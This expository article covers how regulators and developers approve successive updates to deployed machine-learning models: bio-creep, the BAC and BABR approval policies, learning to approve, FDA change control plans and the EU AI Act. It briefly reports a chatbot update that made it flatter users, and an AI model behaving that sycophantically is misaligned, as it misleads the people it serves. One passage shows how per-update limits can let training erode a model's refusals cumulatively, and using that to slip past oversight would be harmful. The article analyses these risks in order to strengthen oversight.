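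Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet, so public records can understate them. The failures that become public are likely to be the ones users notice, such as a chatbot suddenly flattering everyone. Davis and colleagues describe another example, a sepsis model that a hospital temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic. A model that gets slightly worse every month is less likely to be reported, especially if nobody keeps the old version for comparison.

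## How successive updates are approved

Before a company replaces a deployed model, someone has to judge whether the new version is good enough. For medical software in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes part of that judgement. Historically, it approved only locked algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it published a discussion paper on letting manufacturers make planned updates without a new review each time, and researchers began to examine what could go wrong.

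### Locked or updating

The main argument for locking is that doctors keep using the version the regulator tested, so the evidence behind the approval still applies. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, add that software is much easier to change than a drug, and that companies can have commercial reasons for changes that do not help patients. Drug companies have used such changes to extend patents, sell a supposedly improved product and keep changing the benchmark that competitors must meet.

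The argument for updating a model is that a locked one keeps making the same mistakes. When ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist, reached the market, it detected 87% of patients with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of those without one (its specificity). Training on more scans might improve both figures. A locked model can also become out of date, as the children's emergency model did.

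Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, an essay in *Science*, that the central risks come from concept drift, covariate shift and model instability, which the choice between locked and adaptive algorithms does not address. They propose that regulators and companies continuously monitor how systems work where they are used. They also warn, in a quotation in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, that small, often unrecognised updates can cause large mistakes.

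Their objection is sound, since locking stops only system drift. But monitoring depends on outcomes that can arrive late. In an example from Feng and colleagues, researchers check a blood test for cancer against doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months. Monitoring also doesn't determine which updates to accept.

### Bio-creep and repeated testing

Regulators sometimes approve a new drug even if it is slightly less effective than an existing one, as long as the difference is within a set margin. If each new drug is compared with the latest one approved, effectiveness can fall a little with each approval, which researchers call bio-creep.

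Approval, like monitoring, needs a fixed reference to keep small losses from accumulating. Suppose a regulator lets each update of a diagnostic model be up to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the previous version. Ten updates can each meet this standard and together lower accuracy from 90% to 85%. If every update instead has to come within 0.5 points of the original, the tenth version must still reach 89.5%, apart from testing errors.

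Requiring each update to improve something does not prevent gradual decline if performance has more than one measure. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update improves one measure, but together they lower both by 1.25 points. After eight updates that alternate in this way, both measures have fallen by 5 points.

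Bad updates can also pass by chance. If a company submits 100 useless updates and the regulator tests each at a 5% error rate, about five will pass. The chance that none passes is 0.6%. The regulator could keep the chance of any false approval below 5% by testing each update at 0.05%, but real improvements would then need much stronger evidence to pass.

### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who proposes a new version of a diagnostic model at every step. They call an update acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity is higher than the reference version's and neither is more than 5 points lower. They compared several approval policies, including four simple ones: never update, approve everything, test each update against the original, or test it against the latest approved version. Both tests have a 5% error rate.

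The other two policies control how many bad approvals occur over time. Under BAC ("bad approval count"), an update has to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. BAC also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-step window to 0.2. If 15 proposals share this error budget equally, each faces a test with an error rate of about 1.3%. Each share becomes available again when its test leaves the window. With an infinite window, the budget would eventually run out and approvals would almost stop.

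BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") enlarges the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, the last version to pass such a test. Feng and colleagues tied the increase to new benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar versions.

The table shows sensitivity averaged over 50 runs. In the first scenario, the proposals get worse in the alternating way described above. In the second, they improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, one model is retrained on a growing dataset, and in the fourth, each proposal is 4 points better than the approved version. The first two columns give sensitivity at the end of the run, and the last two give its average over the whole run.

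| Policy | Worsening, at end | Alternating, at end | Growing data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
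| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Comparing each update with the latest version led to bio-creep when the proposals were getting worse. The policy approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about 7 points. Comparing updates with the original version prevented most of that loss but failed in the alternating scenario. The original was poor in that scenario, so once the model had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still pass. The policy of comparing with the original approved about 42 updates and ended 5 points below the policy of comparing with the latest version.

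BAC and BABR avoided both failures but were slower to approve good updates. When improvements were large, average sensitivity under these policies was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than when each update was compared with the latest version, and about 3.5 points lower than when every update was approved. Feng and colleagues' text describes a 4-point gap between the final models under BABR and under comparison with the latest version, but their table gives both a final sensitivity of 80.2%. Approving every update led to only 80.3%, so the simulated models apparently had a ceiling that they had time to reach even under the slower policies. If large improvements had kept coming, the gap in sensitivity might have lasted.

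Never updating was the best policy only when every proposal made the model worse, and approving everything was best when the proposals were good. A regulator doesn't know in advance which situation applies, which is the main reason to accept the delay that BAC and BABR cause.

### When the patients change too

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues also tested BAC with proposals that were worse than the current model on average but better at certain points in a repeating cycle. BAC approved some of them at those points, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a model that never changed.

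Drift also makes the original version a poor standard for judging updates. Suppose its accuracy was 90% at release but is only 80% on today's patients. An update with 81% accuracy would outperform it, yet patients would receive worse predictions than they did at release. Comparing the two versions on old data does not help, because those data no longer represent current patients.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, concludes that keeping the original algorithm locked "is not safe either". The proposed method, learning to approve, uses the cost of making no prediction as its standard instead of the original model. In a hospital, that could be the cost of referring the patient to a specialist or ordering another test.

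The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving everything. After each batch of labelled cases, it gives more weight to the strategies with lower losses by multiplying each weight by e^(−λ · loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescaling the weights to add up to one. With λ at 1.6, a typical value in Feng's simulations, if one strategy's loss is 0.1 lower than another's, its relative weight grows by 17% per step, or about fivefold in ten steps. The deployed system combines the versions selected by the strategies, and it abstains more often when the strategies that abstain have lower losses.

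Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, even if the data shift in response to the approvals. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining, so the guarantee is fairly loose. It applies to the average over the whole period, not to each step. It also requires correct labels for a representative sample at every step and a known limit on how far the data can shift in one step.

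In four simulations, the version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy. One simulation was designed to defeat ordinary testing by shifting the data whenever a test approved an update.

Feng also replayed ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to test a model that predicted deaths and that a developer retrained every quarter. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for learning to approve, though Feng considers blind approval too risky in practice. The dates in these records are only approximate, which probably made the drift look milder than it was.

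### A limit on each step

Feng's assumption limits how far the data move in one step, but not in total. A second replay, on Yelp reviews, shows that small changes can add up. A model trained on reviews from January 2008 predicted star ratings with an average error of 0.85 stars, which rose to 1.15 by 2018, an increase of only about 0.002 stars a month. Learning to approve can tolerate this build-up because it keeps retesting the versions and can stop predicting.

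A rule that limits only the size of each update has no such safeguard. Suppose an engineer requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive versions of a language model to be at most 0.0002. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any output or group of outputs can then change by at most

√(0.0002 / 2) = 0.01

or one percentage point per update. Over 100 updates these limits add up to 100 points, which is no restriction at all, since no probability can change by more than that.

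If every update pushes in the same direction, 100 updates, each as large as the limit allows, can lower the probability that a model refuses a certain request from 92% to 8%. Updates in random directions would largely cancel out, but training that consistently rewards compliance would not push at random. A second limit, on total change from the original version, would stop this build-up, but it has to be wider than the limit on each update to leave room for useful learning.

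### The FDA's change control plans

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a compromise between locking a device and updating it freely, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers submit a list of specific changes, a protocol for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition (2025) keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

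One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan did not include it.

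Several of the recommendations protect against bio-creep. The manufacturer should test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. It should also assess the cumulative effect of all changes. This assessment matters when each change looks beneficial on its own, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Testing each update against only the latest and original versions can miss a gradual loss of earlier improvements. Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy, improves to 80%, and then loses 0.5 points with each update. If the tests allow a loss of 0.5 points from the latest version and require each update to be at least as good as the original, 20 updates can pass while erasing the whole gain. BAC would prevent this because it also compares each update with the 80% version. An appendix to the guidance includes a question about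 how the manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version". That comparison would catch the decline if the manufacturer included the best earlier version.

The reference can also change from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. By law, the comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan. But if the FDA later clears the modified device in a new application, that version can serve as the reference for others. A series of small declines across products is therefore still possible, although the FDA reviews each new reference.

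The guidance also covers software that updates itself automatically, and suggests limiting the range of those updates. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as changes take effect, and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The plans are meant to prevent unplanned changes to the system, while planned changes and outside drift remain under supervision.

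### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) also combines prevention and supervision. For high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act treats these feedback loops as at least partly preventable by design. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, which treats other drift as something to supervise.

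As adopted, the EU AI Act set August 2026 as the date its requirements would start to apply to most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Evidence that the rules work

Regulators are adopting change control plans faster than evidence of their effects is accumulating. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market for devices. In August 2026, an international forum of regulators finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. These developments show that regulators and manufacturers find the plans usable, but they do not show that devices with plans stay more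 accurate than locked ones.

The evidence for the rules is mostly indirect. Feng and colleagues' simulations give good reason to compare updates with more than one earlier version, but they include no real patients and mostly assume a stable population. Feng's hospital study was a replay rather than a live deployment, and the Yelp task is not medical. The FDA's examples are all hypothetical.

Generative models will be harder to fit into such plans, because a plan has to list specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and one change to a generative model can affect many kinds of answer at once. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how medical devices that use these models should be evaluated before release and monitored afterwards.

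Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without rejecting too many good updates. They suggest letting such a policy handle routine updates while human experts do a full review every couple of years. Under the FDA's plans, manufacturers have to keep the test results for every modification, so those results could be used in the reviews and in a study of whether the plans work.
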